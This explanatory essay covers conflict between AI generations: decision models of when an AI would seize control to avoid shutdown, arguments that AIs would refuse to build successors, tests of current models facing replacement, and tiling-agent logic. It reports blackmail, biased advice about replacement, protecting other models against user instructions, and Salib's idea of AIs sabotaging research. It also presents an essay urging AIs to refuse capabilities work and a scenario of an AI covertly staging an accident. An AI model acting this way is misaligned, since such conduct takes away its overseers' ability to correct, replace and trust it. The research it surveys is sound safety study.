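Even so, AIs may be able to fight before they have reliable ways to commit to agreements, and early competition may make such methods risky to adopt. Some facts about a complicated agent may also be too hard to prove. Clifton and colleagues add a possibility that Goldstein's model leaves out: a conflict may be terrible for humans without leaving the AIs worse off by their own standards. A spiteful agent, for instance, might count its opponent's losses as a gain and prefer fighting to any peaceful split. Better ways to commit wouldn't help, because there would be no deal that both sides preferred to fighting.

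*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) finds a motive for attack even when nobody's strength is changing. In its model, an AI receives 1 unit of reward per period, with future rewards discounted by a factor δ per period, and humans shut it down in any given period with a fixed probability q. The AI can seize control by giving up C units of reward once, which always succeeds and makes it permanently safe. Cooperating is worth 1/(1 − δ(1 − q)), because the AI must survive each period to receive the next reward. Seizing control now is worth δ/(1 − δ) − C, because the AI receives no reward in the current period and loses C.

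With a discount factor δ of 0.99 and a shutdown risk q of 1% per period, cooperating is worth 50.25 and seizing control is worth 99 − C, so the AI would seize control if C were less than 48.75 periods' worth of reward. With a δ of 0.9 and a 10% risk, that threshold falls to about 3.7. With a δ of 0.5, the AI would not seize control even if C were zero and the risk were 50%. An older model facing retirement is in a similar position, and the faster a company replaces its models, the higher q is.

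Saklakov then adds a human authority that can either trust the AI or shut it down first. If the AI would lose nothing by seizing control, the authority should expect it to do so and strike first. Stable peace is possible only if a takeover would leave the AI worse off, and Saklakov hopes to ensure this mainly by giving the AI values that make a takeover unattractive. Goldstein instead looks for terms that would keep the peace between sides whose goals conflict.

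The conclusion that peace is impossible depends on q staying the same even if the humans decide to trust the AI. If trusting it meant that they would never shut it down, q would be zero. With a δ of 0.99, cooperating would then be worth 100 and seizing control at most 99, so the AI would have no reason to attack. But humans can't guarantee that they will never change their minds. This is another commitment problem, except that here the humans, who control the off-switch, are the ones who can't make a credible promise. A company that promises to keep a model running for a long time has the same problem.

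Saklakov also assumes that a takeover cannot fail and that the two sides never bargain, so the results probably overstate the danger from an AI that is only about as strong as its opponents. There is only a conjecture for the case of several AIs, which is that if even one of them has something to gain from seizing power, the others may be drawn into the conflict.

### Refusing to switch the successor on

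An attack needs a reasonable chance of success, but an agent can refuse to build its successor without being able to beat anybody. Gans argues that an AI would do exactly this under two assumptions:

- An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs, each with a specialised goal.
- To gain more power, it must employ an AI that specialises in accumulating power.

His Proposition 3 is that no AI with another goal will then switch on a power-accumulating AI. Suppose an AI that makes paperclips has 100 servers and cannot defend them. It could switch on a specialist whose goal is to become as powerful as possible. The specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take the 100 servers to gain still more power. A rule requiring the specialist to hand over any resources it didn't need would not help, because it would need them all. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips,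 so it leaves the specialist off and makes some with the servers it has.

The paperclip AI can still employ a research specialist, for example one that finds out how to make paperclips from wood. Gans assumes that a research AI gathers no power, so the paperclip AI can always withhold resources from it. The research AI would not switch on a power specialist either, since it would face the same problem as the paperclip AI. AIs would therefore become better at their work but obtain resources only by trade, and humans would be no worse off for having created them.

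The distinction between research skill and power is the weak point. An AI that is very good at writing software is likely to be good at breaking into computers, whatever its goal is. If research skills bring power, the paperclip AI would have to treat its research assistants as threats too, or it would give one of them power by mistake.

Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could give the specialist a more helpful goal, such as collecting resources for it and then stopping. Extending Bostrom's point about agents that can never be sure they have finished, he argues that the specialist would keep going because it might not be able to return after switching itself off. It would then use up resources that could have become paperclips. But this shows only that the specialist would be wasteful. If it captured 10,000 servers and wasted 9,000 of them, the paperclip AI would still be much better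 off than it was with 100. The paperclip AI should refuse to build the specialist only if it expects to end up with less than it already has.

### Salib's argument

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib, drops Gans's requirement that improvement go through specialists. Salib starts from the usual reasons for humans to fear advanced AI. A highly capable agent can have almost any goal. Whatever its goal, it has reason to seek power and resources and to protect itself. And it is hard to make a more capable agent share one's goals. These reasons apply whether the builder is a human or a machine, so a capable AI has the same grounds to fear an improved one.

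Salib sees two problems with an AI trying to pass its goals to a successor by copying the code for its own training objective, an option that might seem to make the task easier for AIs than for humans. If the objective gives an agent credit only for paperclips that it makes itself, a successor with the same objective would compete with it. The AI may also have learned a different goal from the one in the code. Suppose it earned rewards for making paperclips, but learned to value bending metal. A successor trained on the same objective might find that casting paperclips is faster, and learn to value casting. This would be a disaster for the older AI, even though it would please the developers.

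Something like this happens in real systems. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI had to collect keys and open chests in a virtual world, and was rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were always more chests than keys, so it was worth picking up every key. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. To pass on such a goal deliberately, an AI would first have to find it among billions of parameters.

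According to Salib, whether an AI refuses to improve itself depends on the order in which three abilities emerge: making a more capable version of itself, foreseeing the risk from that version, and aligning it, meaning giving it the current version's goals.

| Order in which the abilities emerge | What the AI does | Danger to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, foresee, align | Improves itself for a while, then stops until it can align | Moderate |
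| Improve, align, foresee | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| Foresee, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| Foresee, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, foresee, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, foresee | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because he expects easier abilities to emerge first. To foresee the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable agent might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must also be able to do machine-learning research beyond the state of the art. Aligning the result is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with the intended goals. Humans fit this pattern, since most can follow the argument for AI risk, but only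 a few can advance the technology and nobody has solved alignment.

He therefore predicted that progress would level off when AIs reached roughly human ability, at least if they had any say in it, because they would want to solve alignment before going further. That would give humans a chance to solve it first.

He also argues that the dangerous orderings would have an upside for humans. If aligning an AI turned out to be easier than improving one, humans should soon manage to align AI, since they can already improve it. But alignment could be easy for an AI and still hard for its developers. An AI can run copies of itself, and it may learn to read its own parameters in a way that doesn't help anyone pass on human values.

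AIs' predicted reluctance to build successors has not noticeably slowed AI research so far. Salib observed in 2024 that GPT-4 could explain the argument, including the risk that one AI poses to another, but was not yet very good at machine-learning research. In August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development by the company's own measure. This suggests that being able to explain the danger is not enough to make an AI refuse. It does not test Salib's prediction directly, because humans still decide what these models work on, and the models may not have lasting goals that a successor could threaten.

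### How good the odds must be

A rational agent doesn't need to be certain that a successor will share its goal before building it, although Salib's AI waits until it has solved alignment. Suppose an agent that wants to preserve an archive has 100 servers and could build a successor that would control 1,000. If the successor shares its goal, all 1,000 will serve the archive. If not, none will. If the value of the servers to the agent is proportional to their number, it builds the successor when the chance of a shared goal is above 10%, or above 1/g for a successor that would control g times as many servers. If the value is proportional to the square root of their number, the chance must be above about 32% in this example. Gans's paperclip AI refuses to build a successor because in its case the chance is zero.

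This weakens the argument for refusal when the potential gain is large. It also gives agents with diminishing returns more reason to refuse, since they have less use for the extra servers.

A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, an essay addressed partly to future AI systems, similarly objects that if alignment is only slightly too hard for humans, a slightly more intelligent AI might solve it and soon lose its reluctance to build a successor. Another commenter thinks that a human-level AI researcher could fairly easily improve itself without changing too much. For instance, it could write itself a better curriculum or reuse its own training method, which has already produced an agent with its goals. This would be slower than building the most capable successor possible, but a careful AI with a lead of a few months might still stay ahead of its rivals.

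Salib's paper offers a partial reply. A copy may compete with the original if its goal refers to itself, and large groups of copies may behave in ways none of them intended. Faster hardware is safer, though an AI that needed a new chip factory would have trouble keeping it secret from humans. A large increase in speed might still change an agent's priorities, because some tasks would no longer be worth its time. These are reasons for caution, but they don't prove that small improvements are dangerous. A series of small, safe steps could add up to a large one, which would weaken the prediction that progress stops near human level.

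Gans had already identified self-modification as the main gap in his argument. If an AI can learn to gain power by itself and keep its original goal as it learns, it has no separate successor to fear and may take everything after all. He leaves open whether an AI can do this. Salib answers that the older AI can lose even without a rival. If changing its own code would give it a different goal, it has the same reason to avoid that change as to avoid building a successor. A backup would offer limited protection, because the new version would decide whether to restore the old one based on its new goal.

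### Whether refusal would stop the successor

Even if nearly every agent refuses, a single agent that doesn't care can build the successor. If 100 AIs each have an independent 99% chance of refusing, the chance that they all refuse is only about 37%. With five AIs, it would be about 95%.

Salib relies partly on such small numbers, since the first AI that can improve itself will be alone and perhaps only a few others will follow closely. He also suggests that AIs may cooperate better than humans, because they could show each other their code, or predict one another's choices if they are exact copies. Thousands of copies of one model may behave almost like a single agent, and could all agree to help build a successor as easily as they could all refuse.

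Salib suggests that the decision to build advanced AI may be a stag hunt, in which each developer would willingly hold back if it could be sure that the others would too. Cooperation would then be easier than in the earlier example of two agents deciding whether to arm, where each did better by arming whatever the other did. The AIs would only need to assure each other that they will hold back, although this is difficult when a new agent may join them at any time.

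Human developers are the harder problem for the AI, because they can build the successor without its help. Salib thinks that a few capable AIs might try to stop them by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code, damaging hardware or producing false results that lead researchers into dead ends. The AIs would also have a motive that humans lack, since developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. Salib presents this sabotage as a way AIs might save humans from building something dangerous, but to the developer it would look much like a preventive attack.

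*AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* turns Salib's prediction into advice. The essay argues that an AI has little to gain from helping. Companies will try to shape each new generation to their own goals, which are unlikely to match those of the current model. A model that helps is building its replacement rather than improving itself, and the company will then discard it. If humans lose control, no particular AI is guaranteed to gain it, since unrestrained competition could be as bad for AI systems as for people. An AI that helps its company move faster also contributes to a race that the company might lose.

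The essay concedes that refusing may change nothing, because a company can keep retraining its model until it complies. One commenter asks whether developers could train the refusals away. The reply is that this may be harder than it sounds, because a model that can tell training from real work may learn to comply only in training. Another commenter points out that developers could use monitoring to stop a model from secretly doing poor work. Each AI may also reason, as human researchers do, that if it refuses, another company's AI will go ahead.

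In the earlier example, the agent with 100 servers needed a 10% chance that a successor with 1,000 would share its goal before it would build one. If refusing meant an 80% chance that somebody else would build a successor that gives the archive nothing, refusing would be worth only 20 servers on average. The agent would then help if there were more than a 2% chance that the successor it builds would share its goal. An agent that expects to be replaced anyway has good reason to help build its successor, if only to influence what comes next.

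An agent could also try to gain time instead of openly refusing to build a successor. In one scenario from the comments, an AI that finds alignment hard but not impossible secretly sets up another AI to cause an accident, hoping that frightened governments will slow research. Meanwhile, it gets humans to work on parts of the alignment problem by presenting them as pure mathematics.

Some participants in tabletop exercises about the future of AI have seen AIs refuse to build successors. One reports that the AIs in their game all had goals that conflicted with humans' goals, but declined to improve themselves rapidly because they did not expect to control the result. In another game, an American AI would not work on better models until people it trusted were in charge, but was still willing to sabotage Chinese research. Humans played these AIs, so the games mainly show that the argument for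 refusal occurs to people when they play an AI.

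## What current AI models do when they face replacement

The arguments for attack and refusal assume an agent that has lasting goals and plans ahead to protect them. It is unclear how well this describes today's language models, the programs behind most AI agents. Since 2025, researchers have tested how these models react when they learn that a newer one will replace them. In the tests, humans decide on the replacement, so a model that resists opposes its operator rather than its successor.

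### The blackmail tests

Anthropic researchers tested 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces (*Agentic Misalignment*, 2025). In a scenario described by SFist (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.6 could read a company's email. It learned that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 pm that day. Without being told to, it wrote an email threatening to blackmail him.

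A model facing replacement could resist because it will stop running, or because the company may want the new system to pursue a different goal. When leading models faced both replacement and a conflict of goals, they chose blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs, VentureBeat reports. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta and 79% for DeepSeek-R1, according to The Decoder. Many models also chose blackmail when there was no conflict of goals and the company was replacing them only to improve performance.

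According to the theories in the last two sections, an agent should normally welcome a stronger successor that shares its goal, so it is puzzling that models resort to blackmail even without a conflict of goals. One possible explanation is that they don't trust the replacement. The Decoder lists this distrust among the models' common justifications, along with doubts about the managers' honesty and the belief that the company would be better off if the model survived. A model that can't inspect its replacement has to rely on what the company says the replacement will do.

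The replacement's values seem to affect how a model responds. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that in fictional tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially if the new model did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means of persuasion and turned to misconduct when the scenario offered nothing else. The blackmail rates therefore come from tests in which researchers deliberately left models few options, and an ordinary workplace would usually offer more.

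### Why the models did it, and what has changed

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, explain this behavior as less strategic. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its training in good conduct consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. This training did not cover situations in which the model had an email account and faced a crisis. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do, an expectation it had probably picked up from science fiction.

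Two of their experiments support this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A change of name should make no difference to an agent that is calculating how to survive. In the other experiment, they trained a model on documents about Anthropic's guidelines for Claude and stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Google DeepMind researchers also concluded in March 2026 that such results came largely from emphatic wording in the prompts (Fortune, 2026).

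An agent playing a part can still send a real email, so role-play can do harm. But role-play does suggest that the behaviour depends on details of the story and that different training can change it.

For Claude models, the 2025 rates are out of date. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic says no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. The result is less informative for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 than for later models, because Anthropic trained those two on scenarios that closely resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models.

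Their experiments also show why training on the test can mislead. Training on about 10,000 examples in which a model simply declined to misbehave cut the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which it also reasoned about its values cut the rate to about 3%. Conversations in which it advised a person facing an ethical dilemma did at least as well with far less text, and the improvement carried over better to other kinds of test. Anthropic has since reported "no new concerning alignment properties" in Claude Opus 5 (*System Card*, 2026).

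Test awareness makes the good results harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a famous test may behave well for that reason alone. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's admission that Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from real use even when it doesn't mention this. The bad results are also harder to interpret, since a model that suspects it is in a story may play the villain. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such misconduct in real use. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recounts that an autonomous agent has since published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code, though nobody had threatened to replace it.

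### Advising on one's own replacement

Blackmail is an extreme reaction, and a model could resist replacement much more quietly by giving biased advice. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models for this. The researchers tell a model that it is a company's current system and ask whether the company should switch to a proposed replacement. The current system might score 80% on a set of benchmarks, for example, and the replacement 81.5%. In a separate run, they give the model the same scores but tell it that it is the replacement.

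A model that advises against switching in both roles may just be cautious, but if it advises against switching as the current system and for switching as the replacement, its advice depends on its role. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which a model favors its own role both times. A model that answered at random would score 25%, but it would also oppose its own role both times equally often, and the researchers say that models hardly ever did so.

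The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It was 77.7% for a version of xAI's Grok 4 Fast and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models were not always less biased, since GPT-5.1 scored 20.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 61.3%. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than two percentage points better. Models cited the cost and risk of switching when they were the current system, but dismissed the same concerns when they were the replacement.

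A model might do this because it argues for whichever side it is assigned, as a lawyer would. To check, Migliarini and colleagues asked each model to judge the same scenarios as an outsider. The outsider's judgments generally matched the replacement's and clashed with the current system's, so most of the distortion came from the current system resisting. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, however, the outsider mostly sided with the current system when the gap was small, so in those cases it was the replacement that overrated itself.

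The description of the successor also mattered. The researchers tested this on Qwen3-30B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that comes in two versions, one of which reasons at length before answering. In the version without long reasoning, the rate fell from 76.6% to 67.9% when they described the new model as a fine-tuned version of the old one, meaning the same model with some further training. The rate was 81.4% when they said they would consult a competitor and compare answers. An explicit instruction to accept replacement lowered it only to 32.1%. In the version with long reasoning, the rate fell from 33.2% to 16.7% when the successor was a fine-tuned version, but the baseline varied so much from run to run that the smaller drop in the other version is the more reliable result.

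Migliarini and colleagues then used real model names and asked models to compare themselves with real rivals. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had the better scores. If this carried over to real decisions, models would resist a replacement from another company more than one from their own product line. The researchers can't say where the preference comes from, and it may simply reflect the sensible idea that a new version from the same company is easier to install.

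Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem. It agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including models with much lower scores. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which had the two lowest self-preservation rates, are the two models that Anthropic trained on imitations of the blackmail test. Some of those imitations gave the model a chance to prevent its own shutdown, so they may have taught it to accept replacement even by a worse model. Predecessors that always accept replacement would avoid conflict, but they would also accept a successor that is worse for everyone.

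### What a model counts as itself

Calling a successor a continuation of the old model makes the successor easier to accept. But what counts as a continuation depends on what the old model is, and for a program that has no obvious answer. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained versions of five models on different answers. One version of each model learned that it is its parameters, another that it is the particular process now running, and others that they are their model family, their goal or their preferences. The training text stated only what "I" refers to and when that thing would cease to exist, with no wishes, plans or value judgments.

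Hao and Ho then gave the models scenarios and asked them to choose among options. In one, an operator wants to shut the model down and delete its parameters, then give its work either to an identical copy running elsewhere or to an unrelated model. In another, the model has built a more capable successor and is about to retire. The model can make the successor a continuation of itself, make it obey the old model, or, as the operator's instructions require, make it follow the operator. The table shows averages across the five models.

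| What the model counts as itself | Accepts an identical copy | Accepts an unrelated model | Makes its successor follow the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 47% | 58% | 96% |
| Its parameters | 74% | 18% | 85% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% | 43% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% | 41% |
| The running process | 11% | 5% | 86% |

A model that identified with its parameters was much more willing to let an operator delete them if a copy existed elsewhere. A model that identified with the running process rejected both replacements, since either would end that process. Models that identified with their goal were the most willing to accept a copy. This is roughly what the theory of conflict predicts for an agent that cares only about its goal, because such an agent loses nothing it values.

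The self-concepts that make a model accept a successor also make it more inclined to choose the successor's character. Models trained to identify with a family, a goal or preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of cases, compared with 4% for models without that training. These self-concepts might therefore reduce conflict between one AI generation and the next while increasing it between AI and humans, the first generation.

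These were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations. The models had no tools, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. Some evidence suggests a similar tendency in models without special training. Lynch and colleagues report that, in simulated evaluations, several Claude models knowingly mislabelled other models' behaviour when they thought a correct label would teach future models worse values. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so their results show that such behaviour can occur, but not how common it is.

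### Models that protect other models

A model may also act to save a different model. For *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a team led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song gave eight models a task and information about their past dealings with another AI. All eight, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted against their users' instructions to prevent the other AI's shutdown, in some conditions in up to 99% of runs. They did this more often for an AI that had cooperated with them, but also did it for some that had not.

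Song told Fortune that the prompt never mentioned protecting the other AI, and that the models learned of the relationship from documents they came across during the task. Emphatic instructions to protect a peer can't explain the result, then, but the models may have been acting out a story about loyal colleagues. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the eight, so it did not repeat its clean record from the blackmail test.

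In remarks reported by Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest two causes. The models may be imitating the way people protect relatives and even strangers, or they may have a general aversion to harming other agents, perhaps even a kind of solidarity among AIs. In a replication, models protected a human employee facing dismissal about as much as an AI facing shutdown. This fits imitation or a general aversion to harm better than solidarity, which should make models protect the AI more.

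This matters for the jungle model, in which the strong take everything because they lose nothing by doing so. A successor with a real aversion to harming other agents would lose something by taking from its predecessor, so it might leave the predecessor alone even if nobody could punish it. But the AI models Song tested weren't competing with the other AI for servers, so their behavior doesn't show whether the aversion would outweigh something the successor badly wanted.

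The models also resisted their own shutdown more strongly when a peer was present. If a developer runs several generations at once, they might support each other against the developer, as the coalitions in Acemoglu and colleagues' model do against a strong newcomer.

These reactions are still far from a strategic conflict between generations. A predecessor planning a preventive attack would have to keep the same goal from one session to the next, estimate how fast its strength was declining and choose when to attack. The models in the blackmail tests reacted to a few emails within a single episode, and no successor was there to bargain or fight back. However, copies of a model tend to act alike, so together they could do some of the damage of a planned attack even if none of them had planned one.

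### Provision for retired models

Besides improving training, developers can reduce resistance to replacement by making replacement less threatening. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the parameters of every model it had released publicly, and of every model it used heavily internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model before retirement and record the model's preferences, if any, about future models, though it doesn't promise to act on them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi called these steps excellent and said they went beyond anything seen at other AI labs.

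Anthropic gave several reasons, including the loss to users who are attached to a model and the possibility that models have interests of their own. Another reason was safety. Some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, so a model with less to lose, or with a way to object, might behave better.

Anthropic tried out the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was broadly neutral about its retirement. The model asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users who valued particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

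Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to it, and others can request access through the company's programming interface. In its interview, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic offered it a newsletter. Staff review the essays before posting them but do not edit them. Anthropic does not promise to keep other models available, because the cost of serving models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company hopes to make past models available again at some point.

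Saklakov's model of shutdown gives a rough idea of how much such provision could help. In the earlier example with a 1% risk of shutdown per period, the AI would seize control if doing so meant losing less than about 49 periods' worth of reward, assuming shutdown leaves it with nothing. If retirement were instead worth half as much to it as running forever, the threshold would fall to about 24 periods. But a stored file that never runs again may be worth nothing to the AI, in which case the threshold would stay at about 49.

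An agent would also have to believe the promise, and Anthropic can change its policy. The promise to store parameters is easy to believe mainly because storage costs so little. Continued access costs more, and Anthropic has provided it only for Opus 3 under these commitments.

This is the closest existing example of providing for a predecessor, but it is humans who provide, while they still control both generations, so it is not evidence that a stronger AI would provide for a weaker one. It also protects the model more than the model's goals. If the agent with the archive of books went into storage, its parameters would survive, but the books might not. In 2025 Anthropic said it was exploring ways to give past models "some concrete means of pursuing their interests", which would come closer to protecting the books.

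## Building a successor that keeps its predecessor's goals

If a successor wants exactly what its predecessor wanted, the predecessor has no reason to attack it or to refuse to build it. *Successor alignment*, by elifland and niplav on the AI Alignment Forum, defines the term as the problem that AIs must solve to build more capable AIs that are aligned to their builders.

### Why an agent would want this

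In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal-directed agent would try to keep its goals from changing. An agent judges its options by its current goals, and a future self with different goals would do less to achieve them. In his example, an arsonist alters a book-loving agent's goals so that it enjoys burning books. The altered agent would destroy its book collection, so the original agent has good reason to prevent the change. The same reasoning applies if the future agent is a separate program.

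The argument depends on how the agent scores the future. Suppose an agent that preserves books could switch to the goal of counting to ten. If it scores the future by its present goal, the switch scores badly. But if it scores each future by whatever goal it will have at the time, the switch guarantees a perfect score, so it should switch. Everitt (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and evaluates the future with its current utility function.

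Omohundro allowed some exceptions. For example, an agent might want to change its own goals to make a threat believable, because others will hesitate to attack an agent that values revenge for its own sake. For the same reason, a weak predecessor might build a successor more vengeful than itself.

Copying a goal can also fail to align the successor, as in Salib's example of an AI that gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself. Suppose there are 100 servers, and the older agent can make one paperclip on each while the newer agent can make three. If both agents want as many paperclips in the world as possible, both want the newer one to have all the servers, because it would make 300. Salib notes that an agent with a perfectly aligned successor might gladly accept being replaced. If each agent counts only its own paperclips, the older one would go from 100 to none by giving up the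 servers, so it has reason to resist.

Salib expects self-centred goals like these to be common. An AI that earned a reward whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would learn very little about making them, so developers have to reward it for its own work. If a self-centred goal is copied into a new agent, the word "I" in it refers to the new agent. A predecessor that cares only about its own output would therefore have to translate the goal so that its successor cares about the predecessor's output.

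### Trusting an agent that cannot be predicted

A predecessor builds a more capable successor to do things the predecessor couldn't have worked out, so it can't check each of the successor's future actions before switching it on. Demski and Garrabrant use the term Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, for trusting a future self or successor to pursue one's goals without being able to predict exactly what it will do. People do a mild version of this when they plan a drive through a new city and leave the individual turns of the wheel for later.

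Suppose a successor asks to wipe half the disks in the archive. It may have discovered a better way to store the books, or it may have stopped caring about them. If the predecessor can't follow the technical explanation, it can't tell which. Even agents with identical goals can therefore fight if the weaker one mistakes the stronger one's better judgement for a change of goals.

Even a successor that sincerely tries to respect its predecessor's wishes may have to decide what those wishes are. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to helping a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may want things that make no sense, and a clever helper could phrase questions so that the toddler seems to want almost anything.

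A predecessor that can't write down its goals might tell its successor to give it whatever it wants, but this gives the successor a reason to change what the predecessor wants. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an AI could satisfy people easily by giving them a drug that makes them care only about the drug. An AI rewarded through a button has a similar reason to seize the button. Demski and Garrabrant find that the incentive to seize the button disappears if the agent evaluates plans with its present utility function instead of predicting future rewards, because that function gives seizing the button a low score. However, the agent still needs to start with the right utility function.

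### The Löbian obstacle

An agent might base its trust in a successor on mathematical proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried this approach in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), which studied agents that approve building successors on the same pattern as themselves, like identical tiles across a floor. According to the reference page *Tiling Agents*, trust in this setting means being able to prove that every later agent's conclusions will be true.

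Suppose the archive agent reasons in a formal system T, a set of axioms and inference rules strong enough for arithmetic. It takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe for the archive. It considers switching on a cleverer successor that uses the same system and follows the same safety rule.

1. The predecessor reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will act only if T proves the action safe.
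2. It can't foresee the individual actions, so it has to reason about all of them at once.
3. To conclude that they will be safe, it needs the principle that whenever T proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
4. T cannot prove this principle in general. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that T proves "if T proves S, then S" only when T already proves S itself.
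5. The predecessor therefore has no proof that switching on the successor is safe, and its own rule forbids it to do so.

The theorem is easiest to follow when S is false. Let S be "1 = 2", and suppose T proves "if T proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2". T also proves that 1 does not equal 2, so it can prove that it never proves "1 = 2". This amounts to proving its own consistency. Kurt Gödel showed that a system of this kind can do that only if it is inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that burning the archive is safe.

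The successor in this story has the right goal and reasons as carefully as its predecessor, but the predecessor still can't accept a claim just because the successor says it has a proof. The predecessor could check each proof as the successor produces it, which is usually far easier than finding the proof. But then it would have to keep running and retain a veto, and a much stronger successor would have to respect that veto.

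### Ways round the obstacle and what they cost

One answer is to give the successor a weaker system. If the predecessor uses T plus the extra axiom that everything T proves is true, it can trust a successor that uses plain T. That successor can trust only an agent with a still weaker system. An agent that starts with 100 such axioms, each covering the system below it, can begin a line of at most 100 handovers. Each generation could justify less than the one before, which is odd for agents that are supposed to grow more powerful. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this weakening but thought that these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle.

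An agent could instead trust its successors without a supporting argument. Demski and Garrabrant warn that this leads to the procrastination paradox. Suppose the archive needs one backup copy at some point. The agent reasons that it can leave the job to its successor, which will either make the copy or leave the job to a successor of its own. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever makes the copy. A good theory would have to allow enough trust to get past Löb's theorem but not so much that agents procrastinate forever.

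Logicians have also looked for systems in which the theorem doesn't arise. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces it to three standard assumptions about an agent that can form sentences about its own beliefs: it believes what follows from its beliefs, it believes that it has the beliefs it has, and it believes whatever the logic proves. The usual models of knowledge in game theory and computer science include these assumptions, and they become inconsistent when such an agent also trusts its own conclusions. The paper presents two alternative logics that avoid the problem and still give a defensible account of human-like knowledge, but they do so by weakening assumptions that most people would readily accept.

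The most active recent work uses probability instead of proof. An agent that thinks a successor is 99% likely to act safely doesn't need a proof that its own reasoning is sound. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason this way, but he didn't show that they would keep their design. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give some results showing that agents would, which they call "mathematical sketches". Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), so each follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its own situation. A policy specifies what to do in every situation.

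In their simplest argument, an agent could rewire itself at noon so that it will lock the archive at midnight, or it could just lock the archive at midnight. The outward behaviour is the same, and they assume that the world is fair, meaning that it rewards agents for what they do and not for how they are built. The policy with rewiring is then never better than the policy without it, so the agent has no reason to modify itself.

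Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent chooses its entire policy in one enormous calculation and never has to trust a later self, so they turn to an older version of UDT that makes one choice at a time. This version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that its other self will press green, it presses red, and both selves may end up pressing red for only $5. Such an agent would want to modify itself to coordinate better. To rule this out, Demski and colleagues first assume that no such coordination problems exist, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable", and then try to replace it with narrower ones.

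These results also don't address the case of a stronger successor. In their formal setting, the unmodified agent could already do anything a modified version could, so self-modification never gives it a new ability. The utility function stays fixed too. The results show that a certain kind of agent has no incentive to tamper with its own decisions, but not how it could build a cleverer agent and give it the right goal.

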